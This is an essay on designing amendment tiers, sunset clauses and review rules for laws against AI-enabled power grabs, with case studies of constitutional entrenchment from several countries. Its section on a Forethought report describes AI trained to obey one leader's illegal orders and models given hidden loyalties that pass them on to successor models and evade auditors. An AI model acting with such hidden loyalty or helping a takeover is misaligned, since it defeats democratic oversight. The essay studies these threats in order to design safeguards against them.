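# Tiered amendment rules, sunset clauses and mandatory review for laws against AI power grabs

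## Why a safeguard can be too easy or too hard to change

An AI power grab is the use of artificial intelligence by one person or a small group to take or keep power outside lawful and democratic limits. Lawmakers in the United States have begun to draft rules that would make one harder, and researchers have proposed many more. The people with the most to gain from repealing these rules may be the people in office, so the rules need protection from them. But AI changes quickly, and a definition or number that made sense when the legislature voted may be useless a few years later. A procedure that stops opponents from repealing a rule also stops supporters from repairing it.

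### Statutes, orders and constitutions

Most laws are ordinary statutes. A legislature passes a statute by simple majority, meaning more than half of the votes cast, and a later legislature can amend or repeal it in the same way. (In the United States the president normally has to sign as well.)

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies, and requires no vote. A valid order has the force of law and rests on power given to the president by the Constitution or by a statute. According to *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing, each president can generally amend, repeal or replace the orders of earlier ones. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W.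 Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009.

A constitution ranks above both. It creates the legislature, the executive and the courts, and it usually limits what each may do. It also contains an amendment formula, which sets out who must agree before the text can change. The American formula is demanding because it requires supermajorities, which are shares larger than one half. Annenberg Classroom's *Article V* explains that the usual route needs two thirds of the Senate (67 of 100) and two thirds of the House (290 of 435) to propose an amendment, and then 38 of the 50 states to ratify it. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it.

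A rule is entrenched when changing it takes more than a simple majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* illustrates why this matters with an imaginary queen, Regina, who holds every power of government except the power to legislate on religion. It is doubtful that this restriction binds her if she can lift it whenever she likes, but it starts to look like a real limit if she must first persuade two thirds of her subjects. Entrenchment comes in degrees, from a law that a modest supermajority can change to a clause that no majority can ever amend.

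### What an AI power grab would look like

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out instructions, and workers have to turn up, so a ruler who orders something outrageous risks refusal. AI that can do all of those jobs would remove that risk. The report identifies three ways this could help someone seize power.

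The most visible risk is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army under pressure from a rival replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. The whole army would not have to be automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

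An AI system's loyalty could also be hidden. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about company executives in this case. A chief executive who has replaced most staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to the next, until one ended up inside the armed forces. The three authors conceded that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, and that detection methods would improve. But they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or may not get to see the training data and the inside of the model.

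The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Rival groups could hold each other in check if they all had such AI, but the paper predicts that few people will. Rising costs may leave only a few developers, or one, and security rules inside each developer may restrict the strongest systems to a handful of senior people. Outsiders might not even know how strong those systems were. The three factors also reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI inside a company is the obvious tool for planting hidden loyalties in the next model, and a head of state with sole use of a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

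This argument is based on a mechanism, with no completed case to support it. All three factors assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also assume that governments and armies deploy it widely. The paper still recommends putting safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help a plotter, so legislators would have to write them while the technology is still changing.

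Some proposed limits on government use of AI would, if passed, be ordinary statutes, which a later Congress could repeal through the ordinary legislative process. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or run mass surveillance at home. Her office says it would also require humans to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill with similar limits on 2 June, described in her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Slotkin expected her text to go into the annual defence policy bill, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. By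 July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Other proposals deal with the models themselves. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on secret loyalties, recommends tight access controls and tamper-proof logs where developers build their systems. It also recommends audits that probe a model's behaviour from outside and audits that search its internals for malicious patterns. Another kind of rule requires developers to tell the government what they are building, and the United States had such a rule for less than fifteen months.

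### Too easy to undo

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to disclose their training activities, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. These reports bear directly on the exclusive-access problem, because a small group can't keep its lead secret if it has to report it to someone outside.

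The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Biden's drafters had plainly considered that these numbers might become outdated, because they made them only defaults. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". It is hard to fault this as a way to keep the details current.

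Nothing in Biden's AI order protected it from revocation. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 earlier orders and memoranda. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list, item (ggg), between orders on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank. In the statement of purpose that opens The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump cited diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation as reasons. The document mentions artificial intelligence only in the title of the revoked order. Congress's role was limited to receiving a letter, which Trump sent to the Speaker of the House on 17 March. He reported the revocation under emergency-powers law because Biden's order had amended an earlier one on cyberattacks.

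All of this was lawful, and it need not have been a bid for power. A new president disliked his predecessor's policies and used a tool that every president has. But a president who did intend a power grab could use the same tool with one signature.

A successor who thought Trump's own order on advanced models too weak or too strong could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Under Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary, so its coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part. The text in the Federal Register also says that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

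Congress could have written Biden's reporting duty into a statute, which would have helped, though perhaps less than one would hope. Aziz Huq, a constitutional scholar at the University of Chicago, told Gultasli in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* that American democracy is eroding "under the cover of law". The independence of the civil service rests largely on federal statutes, which Huq thinks the administration has been quite successful in attacking or ignoring. By contrast, the Constitution spreads the running of elections across states and localities, which Huq says makes a federal takeover extremely difficult to attempt. Huq is a severe critic of the administration and was speaking in an interview, so this is only an informed reading. Huq also doesn't treat constitutional text as a guarantee, and puts much of the blame on the Supreme Court's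 interpretation of it.

In their Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also admit that a powerful leader could strip away many safeguards on the path to power. They reply that one person acting alone couldn't remove some of them, that good arguments and efficient design make others harder to remove, and that a leader who never sees a clear opening may never try to seize power. The last point seems the strongest, but it assumes that the safeguards are still in place when the opening would otherwise appear.

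### Too hard to correct

Protecting a whole rule, including its numbers, from change by a simple majority is a natural response, but the numbers can become outdated, as one did in Kentucky.

Section 246 of the state's constitution caps the pay of public officers in dollars. The original cap, set in 1891, was $5,000. A 1949 amendment replaced it with ceilings of $12,000 for officers with statewide duties, $8,400 for circuit judges (the state's trial judges) and $7,200 for nearly everyone else. By March 1962, it took $128.90 to buy what $100 had bought in 1949, and trial judges across the country were earning $15,700 on average.

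Instead of waiting for another amendment, the legislature made every circuit judge a "special commissioner" of the state's highest court, a second job with statewide duties. The job paid $2,400 a year, which raised a circuit judge's total pay to $10,800. In *Matthews v. Allen* (1962), a majority of the Court of Appeals of Kentucky upheld the payment but did not rest its decision on the second job. It reasoned that the cap did not specify whether it was in 1949 or present-day dollars, while another section required "adequate compensation" for judges. The two provisions were compatible only if the cap referred to purchasing power. On that reading, the $8,400 cap had risen to $10,827.60, almost exactly the total the legislature had approved.

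Judge Bird agreed that the judges should get the money but objected to the majority's reasoning. Bird would have accepted the second job as genuine and kept the dollar limits. Bird wrote that reinterpreting the limits would "all but eradicate the ink" of section 246, and that such a change was for the people to make. The court's own judges were paid under the same section, so they had a stake in the outcome. The majority's view prevailed, and a Kentucky Legislature provision has since required officials to recalculate the ceiling each year, beginning in 1977, from the consumer price index. The Kentucky Constitution's *Maximum limit on compensation of public officers* (1949) still lists $12,000, $8,400 and $7,200.

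The entrenched number did not quite hold. Officials worked around it, and then a court changed its meaning without changing the words. The result was sensible for judges' salaries, but the same habit could be dangerous with a safeguard against a power grab, because an obsolete rule gives honest officials a good reason to find a workaround that dishonest officials can also use. Regina, who may not legislate on religion, could likewise order every shop to close on Sundays and call it a common day of rest. The Kentucky court could also rely on a published price index, but a court deciding several years later what 10^26 operations "really" meant would have no agreed equivalent.

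An entrenched rule is also less democratic because it binds people who never voted for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that constitutions should not be entrenched against a sovereign people at all. This objection is especially strong for a law against power grabs, which is meant to keep citizens in control of their government. It would be odd to pursue that aim by making it too hard for them to correct the law's mistakes.

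Four legal devices can help keep a safeguard from being too easy or too hard to change. A tiered amendment rule makes some provisions harder to change than others, so a law's principles can be better protected than its numbers. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A mandatory review clause requires a named body to reassess a law by a set date, and the law stays in force in the meantime. Delegated updating lets an agency or the executive change specified details, such as a threshold, without a new statute.

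## Tiered amendment: different protection for different provisions

*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Landau and Dixon, 2018) describes tiered amendment rules in countries as different as Canada, Ecuador and Ghana. Ghana's Parliament can change most of the constitution by consulting the Council of State, an advisory body, and then approving the change twice by a two-thirds vote, with the president's assent. Changing fundamental rights also requires a referendum with turnout of at least 40 per cent and approval by at least three quarters of those who vote.

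A uniform amendment formula sets one procedure for changing any part of the text. The US Constitution's formula is nearly uniform. Its only exception still in force is that no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent.

An eternity clause bans any amendment of a provision. Germany's constitution has one for human dignity and the federal nature of the state, and Brazil's covers periodic elections and the separation of powers, among other things. A constitution can also be impossible to amend in practice without one. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert (2023), in *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution*, argues that every attempt to amend the American text, on any subject, will now fail.

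Judges sometimes add a tier of protection that the constitution's text does not contain. Most amendments in India need a majority of all members in each house of Parliament and two thirds of those voting. Amendments that affect the states' powers also need the consent of most state legislatures. In *Bharati v. Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that no amendment could violate the constitution's "basic structure". Parliament later amended the constitution to say that no such limit existed and that courts could not review amendments, and the Court struck down both changes. The basic structure doctrine works much like an eternity clause, except that judges decide case by case what it covers.

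### Why one threshold serves badly

Landau and Dixon begin their case for tiers by arguing that easy and hard amendment each have advantages. Easy amendment lets a majority update outdated text and override judges when it reasonably disagrees with them. It also protects judges, because a government that can respond to an unwelcome ruling with an amendment has less reason to pack the court or scrap the constitution. Hard amendment stops a passing majority from rewriting the rules in its own favour. Would-be autocrats have other methods, such as bribing or threatening judges, but some of their aims require changing the text. For example, a president who has served two terms would struggle to convince anyone that a two-term limit allows a third.

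An obvious compromise is a moderate threshold, and Landau and Dixon acknowledge some evidence for it. Donald Lutz studied thirty national constitutions and found that countries were more likely to replace a constitution if it was very easy or very hard to amend. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found the same pattern in a much larger set.

Provisions differ in how often they need updating and in how dangerous it is to change them. A clause that divides tax revenue between the central government and the regions may prove unworkable, or may stop working as the economy changes, so politicians will need to revise it, and a later majority can fix a poor revision. A clause on the powers of the highest court seldom needs updating, and a party that rewrites it may become very hard to remove. A moderate threshold for both could easily be too high for the tax clause and too low for the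 court clause. Landau and Dixon therefore recommend an easy procedure for amending most of the text and a demanding one for the few provisions whose loss would threaten democracy.

Specific rules generally need formal amendment more often than open-ended standards. Dixon (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, points out that courts can update a standard such as equal protection by reinterpreting it, but have much less freedom with a specific rule. Apart from the three amendments that followed the Civil War, nearly all American amendments since the Bill of Rights have made mechanical changes to matters such as presidential elections and terms. Courts rarely update a specific rule as the Kentucky judges did when they adjusted a salary cap for inflation.

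A law against AI power grabs would contain some provisions that should be easy to amend and others that should be hard to amend. A reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations will need regular revision, and an honest mistake in revising it would probably do limited harm. A ban on building military AI that obeys one person's illegal orders should seldom need revision, and repealing it could be the first step in a coup.

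### What belongs on the top tier

Landau and Dixon would reserve the top tier for what they call the democratic minimum core, the institutions and rights that competitive elections need to survive. To identify it, they look for what democracies agree on, using the European Union's conditions for new members: free elections, the right to form parties, a free press, free speech, limits on executive power and access to independent courts. They also look at what leaders attacked when dismantling democracy in countries such as Venezuela and Hungary. The usual targets were courts, electoral tribunals, media regulators and, in presidential systems, term limits.

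Drafters often protect much more than this. Some protect a state religion or monarchy because it expresses national identity, and others protect a bargain between factions. Several constitutions give extra protection to every right they contain. Ecuador's lists an unusually large number of rights, including rights for nature, and its amendment procedures cannot restrict any of them. Doing so requires a constituent assembly, an elected body that writes a new constitution.

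Putting all rights in the top tier defeats the purpose of having tiers. Many ordinary reforms limit somebody's right to something, so a tier that covers all rights also covers much of future politics. The text becomes as rigid as one with a single high amendment threshold, and judges have to update it. Landau and Dixon point out that even people with richer ideas of democracy, who care about participation and social equality, have reason to protect only the electoral core. Voters can then argue about the rest and change their minds.

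An amendment procedure should also suit the threat it guards against. In California, voters can propose a constitutional "amendment" by petition and pass it at the ballot, but a "revision" needs the approval of two thirds of the legislature before it reaches the ballot. The state's courts have tended to treat a change as a revision if it alters the structure of government. In 2009 the California Supreme Court therefore upheld a ballot measure that had ended same-sex marriage. Landau and Dixon think the courts have this backwards, because a popular vote is most valuable when legislators are protecting their own power and most dangerous when a majority wants to take rights from a minority. The most likely opponents of a law against power grabs are people in office, so an amendment procedure they can complete by themselves offers little protection.

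The amendment rule also belongs in the top tier. Otherwise, a government can use an easier procedure to weaken the rule and then change the protected provision under the weakened rule. Nigeria's drafters recognized this risk and protected the amendment rule along with fundamental rights. Protecting both the rule and the provision is called double entrenchment.

### Narrow rules and broad standards

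Drafters can describe the top tier with narrow rules, such as a one-term limit for presidents, or with broad standards, such as "the separation of powers". Landau and Dixon argue that rules alone will fail. Drafters cannot foresee every line of attack, and a list long enough to cover them all would make most of the constitution hard to amend. A government can, for example, leave a free speech guarantee untouched while it takes control of the broadcasting regulator, weakens the courts and then sues its critics for defamation.

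Several changes can also have an effect together that none has alone. Kim Lane Scheppele, who studied Hungary after 2010, found that the ruling party, Fidesz, could defend each of its reforms by pointing to a similar law in another democracy. Together, the reforms made Fidesz very hard to remove. A judge applying a standard can consider the combined effect of such changes, which a judge working through a checklist might miss by approving each one separately.

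A standard depends on the judges who apply it, however, and a leader who is dismantling a democracy has usually begun by undermining them. Ordinary citizens can see when someone is breaking a plain rule. In 2017 allies of Paraguay's president, Horacio Cartes, tried to let him run for a second term through the ordinary amendment procedure, although the constitution plainly required a constituent assembly for any change to the length of terms in office. The Senate passed the proposal. Mass protests followed, the United States and the Catholic Church added pressure, and the lower house voted it down. Landau and Dixon recommend combining a standard, to cover unexpected attacks, with a few rules against the most common ones.

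A rule banning military robots that obey only the president would not stop the president from giving the same machines to the police. A broad standard such as "No one may use AI to escape lawful control" would cover the police as well, but judges would have to decide what it meant.

### How many tiers, and whether to forbid change

Canada's constitution has five amendment procedures. Landau and Dixon usually favor two, plus the possibility of replacing the whole constitution. They argue that every way of attacking the democratic core should face the same high threshold, and that each extra tier tends to make more of the text hard to amend. A simple scheme is also easier for citizens to understand, and therefore to defend.

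Landau and Dixon are wary of eternity clauses, partly because of what happened in Honduras. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and banned any amendment of that limit. Under another article, an official who tried to change the limit would lose office and could not hold another for ten years. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya sought a non-binding poll on whether to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to run again, though he never said so. His side sometimes replied that a democracy must have some way to make fundamental changes. Nobody could point to a lawful way to settle the matter, and the army removed Zelaya in a coup. Landau and Dixon think the ban added to the frustration on both sides, but they still see a place for eternity clauses in some constitutions.

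The limit did not last either. In 2015 the Honduran Supreme Court removed it, although the constitution barred any legislature from changing it. This counts against Landau and Dixon's claim that a clear numerical limit is very hard to undo without a formal amendment, because it shows that a willing court can do so.

### Supermajorities, referendums, single subjects and delays

Most top tiers rely on a larger legislative majority. Drafters can set the threshold precisely, but the same threshold can be a high barrier in one country and no barrier in another. A two-thirds rule forces parties to agree where two or more strong ones compete, but a dominant party may hold two thirds of the seats by itself, as the Congress Party did for long periods in India. Robert Mugabe's party in Zimbabwe strengthened the presidency and abolished the Senate under a two-thirds rule in the 1980s. In 2010 Fidesz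 won more than two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with a simple majority of the votes, and Hungary's constitution required only a two-thirds vote in parliament for an amendment.

Raising the threshold to three quarters would have helped in some of these cases, but a drafter cannot know how large the dominant party will be in twenty years. Weak parties cause a different problem, because a popular president can win over individual legislators with jobs and favours when party leaders cannot discipline them.

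The size of the legislature also affects how hard a supermajority is to reach. *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon and Holden, 2011) gives an example in which every member votes by tossing a coin. A two-thirds majority for change is then reached half the time in a body of 3, 19 per cent of the time in a body of 12, and less than 1 per cent of the time in a body of 100. Larger bodies also take longer to debate and have more members who can hold out for concessions. Dixon and Holden tested the idea on 41 American states and reported that those with larger legislatures amended their constitutions less often. One of their regressions put the effect at about 0.14 fewer amendments a year for a typical increase in size, against an average of 1.37, but the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Real legislators don't vote at random, and if disciplined parties vote as blocks,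 a parliament of 300 may have only two or three independent voters. This helps explain why a dominant party can reach two-thirds so easily.

Referendums move the decision from the legislature to voters. A popular leader may be able to manipulate a referendum, but voters have sometimes rejected proposals from leaders they otherwise supported. In 2000 Zimbabweans rejected a constitution that Mugabe had proposed. In 2007 Venezuelans rejected a package from Hugo Chávez, who was popular at the time, that would have abolished presidential term limits and changed many institutions. Two years later they approved a narrower proposal that ended the limits. Landau and Dixon conclude that a referendum is useful as an additional hurdle but works poorly as the only one.

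A single-subject rule requires a separate vote on each change. Autocrats often bundle a power grab with popular reforms to confuse voters and buy off opponents, and separate votes should make this harder. Landau and Dixon admit that no one has tested the idea. The Venezuelan votes offer little support for it, since voters rejected the bundle but approved a separate proposal on term limits.

Delay may be the most promising tool. Some constitutions require approval in two legislative sessions. In Greece, one parliament must propose an amendment and the next must adopt it, so an election always falls in between. A leader who wants to stay in power usually has a temporary majority and needs to act before it fades, while a lasting majority can still pass its amendment after the delay. The drawback is that a country cannot quickly repair a mistake in a protected provision, which is another reason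 to keep technical details off the top tier.

A higher tier is not always harder to pass. In Ecuador, the National Assembly can make an ordinary amendment alone with the votes of two thirds of its members. The more protected "partial reform" needs a referendum but apparently only a simple majority in the Assembly. A president with a slim Assembly majority and strong public support might find partial reform easier.

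### Protection that expires

A constitution can also protect a provision for a fixed time. The best-known example protected the slave trade. At the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, slave-holding and non-slave-holding states agreed that Congress could not end the trade before 1808, and Article V banned any amendment of that clause until the same year. As the framers intended, the ban stopped either side from reopening the deal while the union was young, and it would have protected a good deal just as it protected this bad one.

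Albert has proposed a form of temporary entrenchment that he calls the entrenchment simulator. Arizona State Law Journal's *Fourth Journal Summary for Upcoming Publication of ASU Law Journal* (2010) presents it as a way to keep many of the benefits of permanent entrenchment with few of the drawbacks. Nobody could amend the protected provision for a set period, even unanimously. Albert thinks five or ten years is too short for new values to take hold, and much more than twenty is too close to permanence. The provision would then move to a higher tier, where citizens could change it if a supermajority approved twice, several years apart. Albert objects to eternity clauses because they leave citizens no lawful way to change their own constitution, whereas the simulator eventually provides one.

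Dixon (2022), in *Constitutional Designment and Amendment*, suggests making both the higher and the lower tier hard to amend at first, then easing the requirements after 10 or 15 years. She wants to stop the losers of the original negotiation from undoing the deal as soon as they do better in elections. She prefers this to a total freeze on amendments, which would prevent a country from correcting design mistakes or responding to an unforeseen crisis.

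Both proposals assume that a provision is most vulnerable when it is new. That is plausible for a constitutional bargain, which gains support as people get used to it, but less so for a safeguard against AI power grabs, because AI will probably be far more useful to a plotter in 15 years than it is now. If the safeguard's protection weakened on Dixon's schedule, it could become easiest to remove just as the temptation to remove it peaked.

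### What courts and crowds have done with tiers

Colombia had almost none of the textual protection that Landau and Dixon recommend. Congress could amend the constitution by majority votes in two sessions, and the Constitutional Court could review amendments only for procedural errors. President Álvaro Uribe had already changed the constitution to allow himself a second term, and his supporters wanted a referendum on a third, which the Court blocked in February 2010.

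When Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a third term for President Álvaro Uribe, it relied on its own doctrine that the power to amend the constitution does not include the power to replace its defining principles. It found that a president in office for twelve years would probably control nearly all the institutions meant to check the presidency, and that challengers would be at a serious disadvantage. The judges surveyed other presidential democracies and found that allowing more than two four-year terms was highly unusual, which made the ruling look less like the judges' personal opinion. Uribe accepted the ruling and did not run.

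Ecuador's constitution had explicit tiers for amendments. Changes to the "fundamental structure" of the state required a referendum, restrictions on rights required a constituent assembly, and the Constitutional Court had to decide which route applied. When President Rafael Correa proposed to abolish presidential term limits, his opponents had a strong argument that he needed at least a referendum, which they thought they could win. In 2014 the Court allowed the proposal to take the easiest route, a vote in an Assembly that Correa controlled. It reasoned in part that ending the limits would expand rights, because voters could choose from more candidates and politicians could run again.

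The opposition then held huge protests, stressing that a change so basic should go to a popular vote. Correa's Assembly passed the amendment in December 2015 but delayed its effect until after the 2017 election, so Correa had to leave office first. His ally Lenín Moreno won that election and then broke with him. In February 2018 Moreno held a referendum, and voters restored the limits by a wide margin.

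Even this nearly failed because Ecuador's top tier covered too much. If abolishing term limits had expanded rights, then restoring them might restrict rights, which only a constituent assembly could do. Moreno feared the Court would rule this way, so he used a legally doubtful manoeuvre to schedule the vote before it could decide.

The contrast with Colombia suggests that judges' independence matters more than the wording they apply. Uribe led a diverse coalition and faced a court with a long record of independence, while Correa controlled most state institutions, including the judiciary. The wording still mattered in Ecuador, because it gave protesters a simple complaint, that the president was avoiding a vote he owed them. That complaint helped to win a decisive delay.

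Hungary's constitution had no amendment tiers. In 2011 petitioners asked the Constitutional Court to strike down amendments that took away its power to review fiscal matters. The Court accepted that limits on amendment might exist but held that it generally had no authority to identify them, citing the lack of an eternity clause or other tier in the text. Landau and Dixon think a clearer text would plausibly have made the judges bolder.

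Perhaps it would have, but Fidesz also claimed that its two-thirds majority could adopt an entirely new constitution, and it adopted one in 2011. Most theorists treat replacement as an act of the sovereign people that no legal limit can bind. Landau and Dixon's *Constraining Constitutional Change* argues that leaders can abuse replacement in the people's name just as they abuse amendment, and that strict limits on amendment may even push leaders towards replacement. It suggests that courts and constitutions might restrain replacement too, although Hungary's judges had already declined a much smaller task.

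Judges who create tiers on their own can also abuse the power. In 2015 India's Supreme Court used the basic structure doctrine to strike down an amendment that gave the executive a much greater role in choosing judges. This preserved the old system, in which judges chose new judges, although few other democracies have anything like it. Landau and Dixon see judge-made tiers as a second-best solution. Most courts will not dare to invent them, and those that do lack clear authority in the cases where a powerful leader is most likely to defy them. Judges also can't easily invent a three-quarters vote requirement or a waiting period, so they usually have to either allow a change or forbid it.

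### Whether the formula matters at all

Tiered protection assumes that amendment rules affect what politicians do, which Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They compared formal amendment rules with "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They had no direct data on attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution, which predicted the current rate better than the rules did. Higher voting thresholds went with more amendments, although drafters presumably set them to make amendment rarer.

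The measure is rough. According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, it makes American amendment culture look fossilised, because nobody ever amended the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. A more serious problem is that countries that replace a constitution often keep the old amendment rule, so the old constitution's amendment rate may partly reflect that rule. If so, Ginsburg and Melton have attributed some of the rule's effect to culture.

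Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, used international surveys of cultural values to study up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. They found that individualistic societies amended more often and that societies uncomfortable with uncertainty amended less. They also note that measures of formal amendment difficulty often don't match amendment rates. Other studies find that stricter rules reduce amendments, so the effect of formal difficulty remains an open question.

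Landau and Dixon reply that these studies count all amendments together, giving a correction to a tax clause the same weight as the abolition of term limits. A count dominated by routine corrections cannot show whether a hard-to-amend top tier protects the democratic core. This criticism of the opposing evidence is fair, but it is not evidence for their own view, which rests on a handful of cases. In several of those, the outcome depended on protests or an unusually independent court.

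If culture does matter, the wording of the top tier might help shape it. Landau and Dixon suggest that people could become more attached to a short, memorable set of protected principles than to a long technical text. The limited evidence on this is mixed. Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Mila Versteeg surveyed Americans about their state constitutions and found that length had little to do with how strongly people supported them, but that people who knew more about their state's constitution identified with it more.

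## South Africa's amendment tiers

Section 74 of the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) sets out three levels of protection against amendment. They have been in force since February 1997, long enough to see how politicians have used them. Voters elect the 400 members of the National Assembly by proportional representation. The National Council of Provinces, the other house of Parliament, has ten delegates from each of the nine provinces. On constitutional amendments, each delegation casts one vote, as its provincial legislature directs.

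| Provision to amend | National Assembly | National Council of Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 (the founding values) and section 74(1), the rule that protects them | 75 per cent of members (300) | Six of nine provinces |
| Chapter 2 (the Bill of Rights) | Two thirds of members (267) | Six of nine provinces |
| Any other provision | Two thirds of members (267) | Six of nine provinces, but only if the amendment affects the Council, changes provincial boundaries, powers, functions or institutions, or concerns a specifically provincial matter |

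The required shares are of all members, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. An ordinary bill needs only a majority of the votes cast, with more than half the members present, so 101 votes can carry it. If an amendment concerns only certain provinces, their legislatures must approve it too.

Section 1 describes South Africa as a democratic state founded on human dignity, equality, the supremacy of the constitution and the rule of law. It also lists universal adult suffrage, a common voters' roll, regular elections and a multi-party system.

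The procedure also forces some delay. At least 30 days before introducing an amendment, its sponsor must publish the details for public comment and send them to the provincial legislatures. If the Council has no vote on the amendment, it must still have a chance to debate it. The Assembly must then wait another 30 days after introduction before voting. The bill may not contain unrelated matters. Two months is enough time to organise protests, but it is much shorter than the Greek delay, which always includes an election.

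### The Cape voters and the enlarged Senate

Long before 1996, South Africa had an entrenched right to vote, which was later lost. The South Africa Act of 1909, the British statute that joined four colonies into one country, let Parliament change most of the constitution by simple majority. But in the Cape Province, men who met certain qualifications could vote whatever their race, and removing voters from the common roll because of their race required two thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together. The same requirement protected section 152, which contained the amendment rule, an arrangement known as double entrenchment.

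The required majority did not protect the Cape's black African voters. In 1936 Parliament moved them to a separate roll, on which they could elect three white representatives to the lower house, according to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*. Enough white politicians supported the change to reach that majority.

The National Party, which won power in 1948 and built the apartheid system, had no such agreement when it set out to remove the Cape's 40,000 or so Coloured voters from the common roll. (Coloured was the official term for people of mixed descent.) It did so in 1951 by an ordinary act. Several of the voters sued, and in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) the country's highest court unanimously struck the act down. The government had argued that Parliament became sovereign when Britain gave up its power to legislate for South Africa, and could now use whatever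 procedure it liked. The judges held that the two-thirds rule still bound it.

Prime Minister D. F. Malan next tried to make Parliament a court that could overrule the judges. The judges struck that down too, because the new court was still Parliament. The journalist Stanley Uys lists three more failures in *The Senate Farce*. A bill to repeal the protection lapsed for lack of votes, Malan withdrew a plan to split the highest court in two, and a last attempt failed at a joint sitting in 1954. Malan then resigned.

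His successor, J. G. Strijdom, enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, of whom 77 would support the government. Before the change, the National Party had 94 members in the lower house and 30 in the Senate, or 124 of the 207 votes in a joint sitting, 14 short of two thirds. According to a May 1955 press report in the archive Papers Past, Strijdom's bill would give him 171 votes, five more than he needed. Part of the gain came from a new way of choosing senators. Uys writes that the largest party in each province now took all of that province's seats, which the parties had previously shared in proportion to their strength.

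The two-thirds rule did not cover the composition of the Senate, so Strijdom needed only ordinary majorities to enlarge it. The Senate approved its own enlargement by 24 votes to 15, according to The Press' *Senate Bill Passed* (1955). Thirteen lecturers at the University of Pretoria, all National Party supporters, signed a petition against it. The law removing the Coloured voters took effect on 18 May 1956, according to South African History Online's *18 May 1956*. It also repealed the clause that had entrenched their vote. Strijdom had also enlarged the highest court, which upheld the scheme in *Collins v Minister of the Interior* (1957) with one dissent.

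Entrenchment therefore protected Coloured voters for about five more years. The government never persuaded two thirds of the existing members, and it never found a way around the rule protecting section 152. It succeeded because an ordinary act could change the membership of Parliament. A law against AI power grabs would have the same weakness if repeal required two thirds of a supervisory board but an ordinary statute could change the board's size.

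The 1996 constitution closes most of this gap. It limits the Assembly to between 350 and 400 members, requires a generally proportional electoral system, and fixes the size of each provincial delegation. Parliament can set the number of Assembly members within that range by ordinary act, but a government would need the votes of two thirds of the Assembly to do what Strijdom did.

### How a court came to review the amendment rules

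When negotiations to end apartheid began in 1990, the two sides disagreed about who should write the new constitution. The liberation movements insisted that only an elected body could do it. The white minority government feared that such a body, which its opponents would control, would ignore minorities' concerns. In 1993 they agreed on an interim constitution under which an elected assembly would write the final text. That text had to comply with Constitutional Principles the negotiators had already settled, and it could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court certified that it complied.

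One of the principles required "special procedures involving special majorities" for amendments, and another required "entrenched" provisions to protect fundamental rights.

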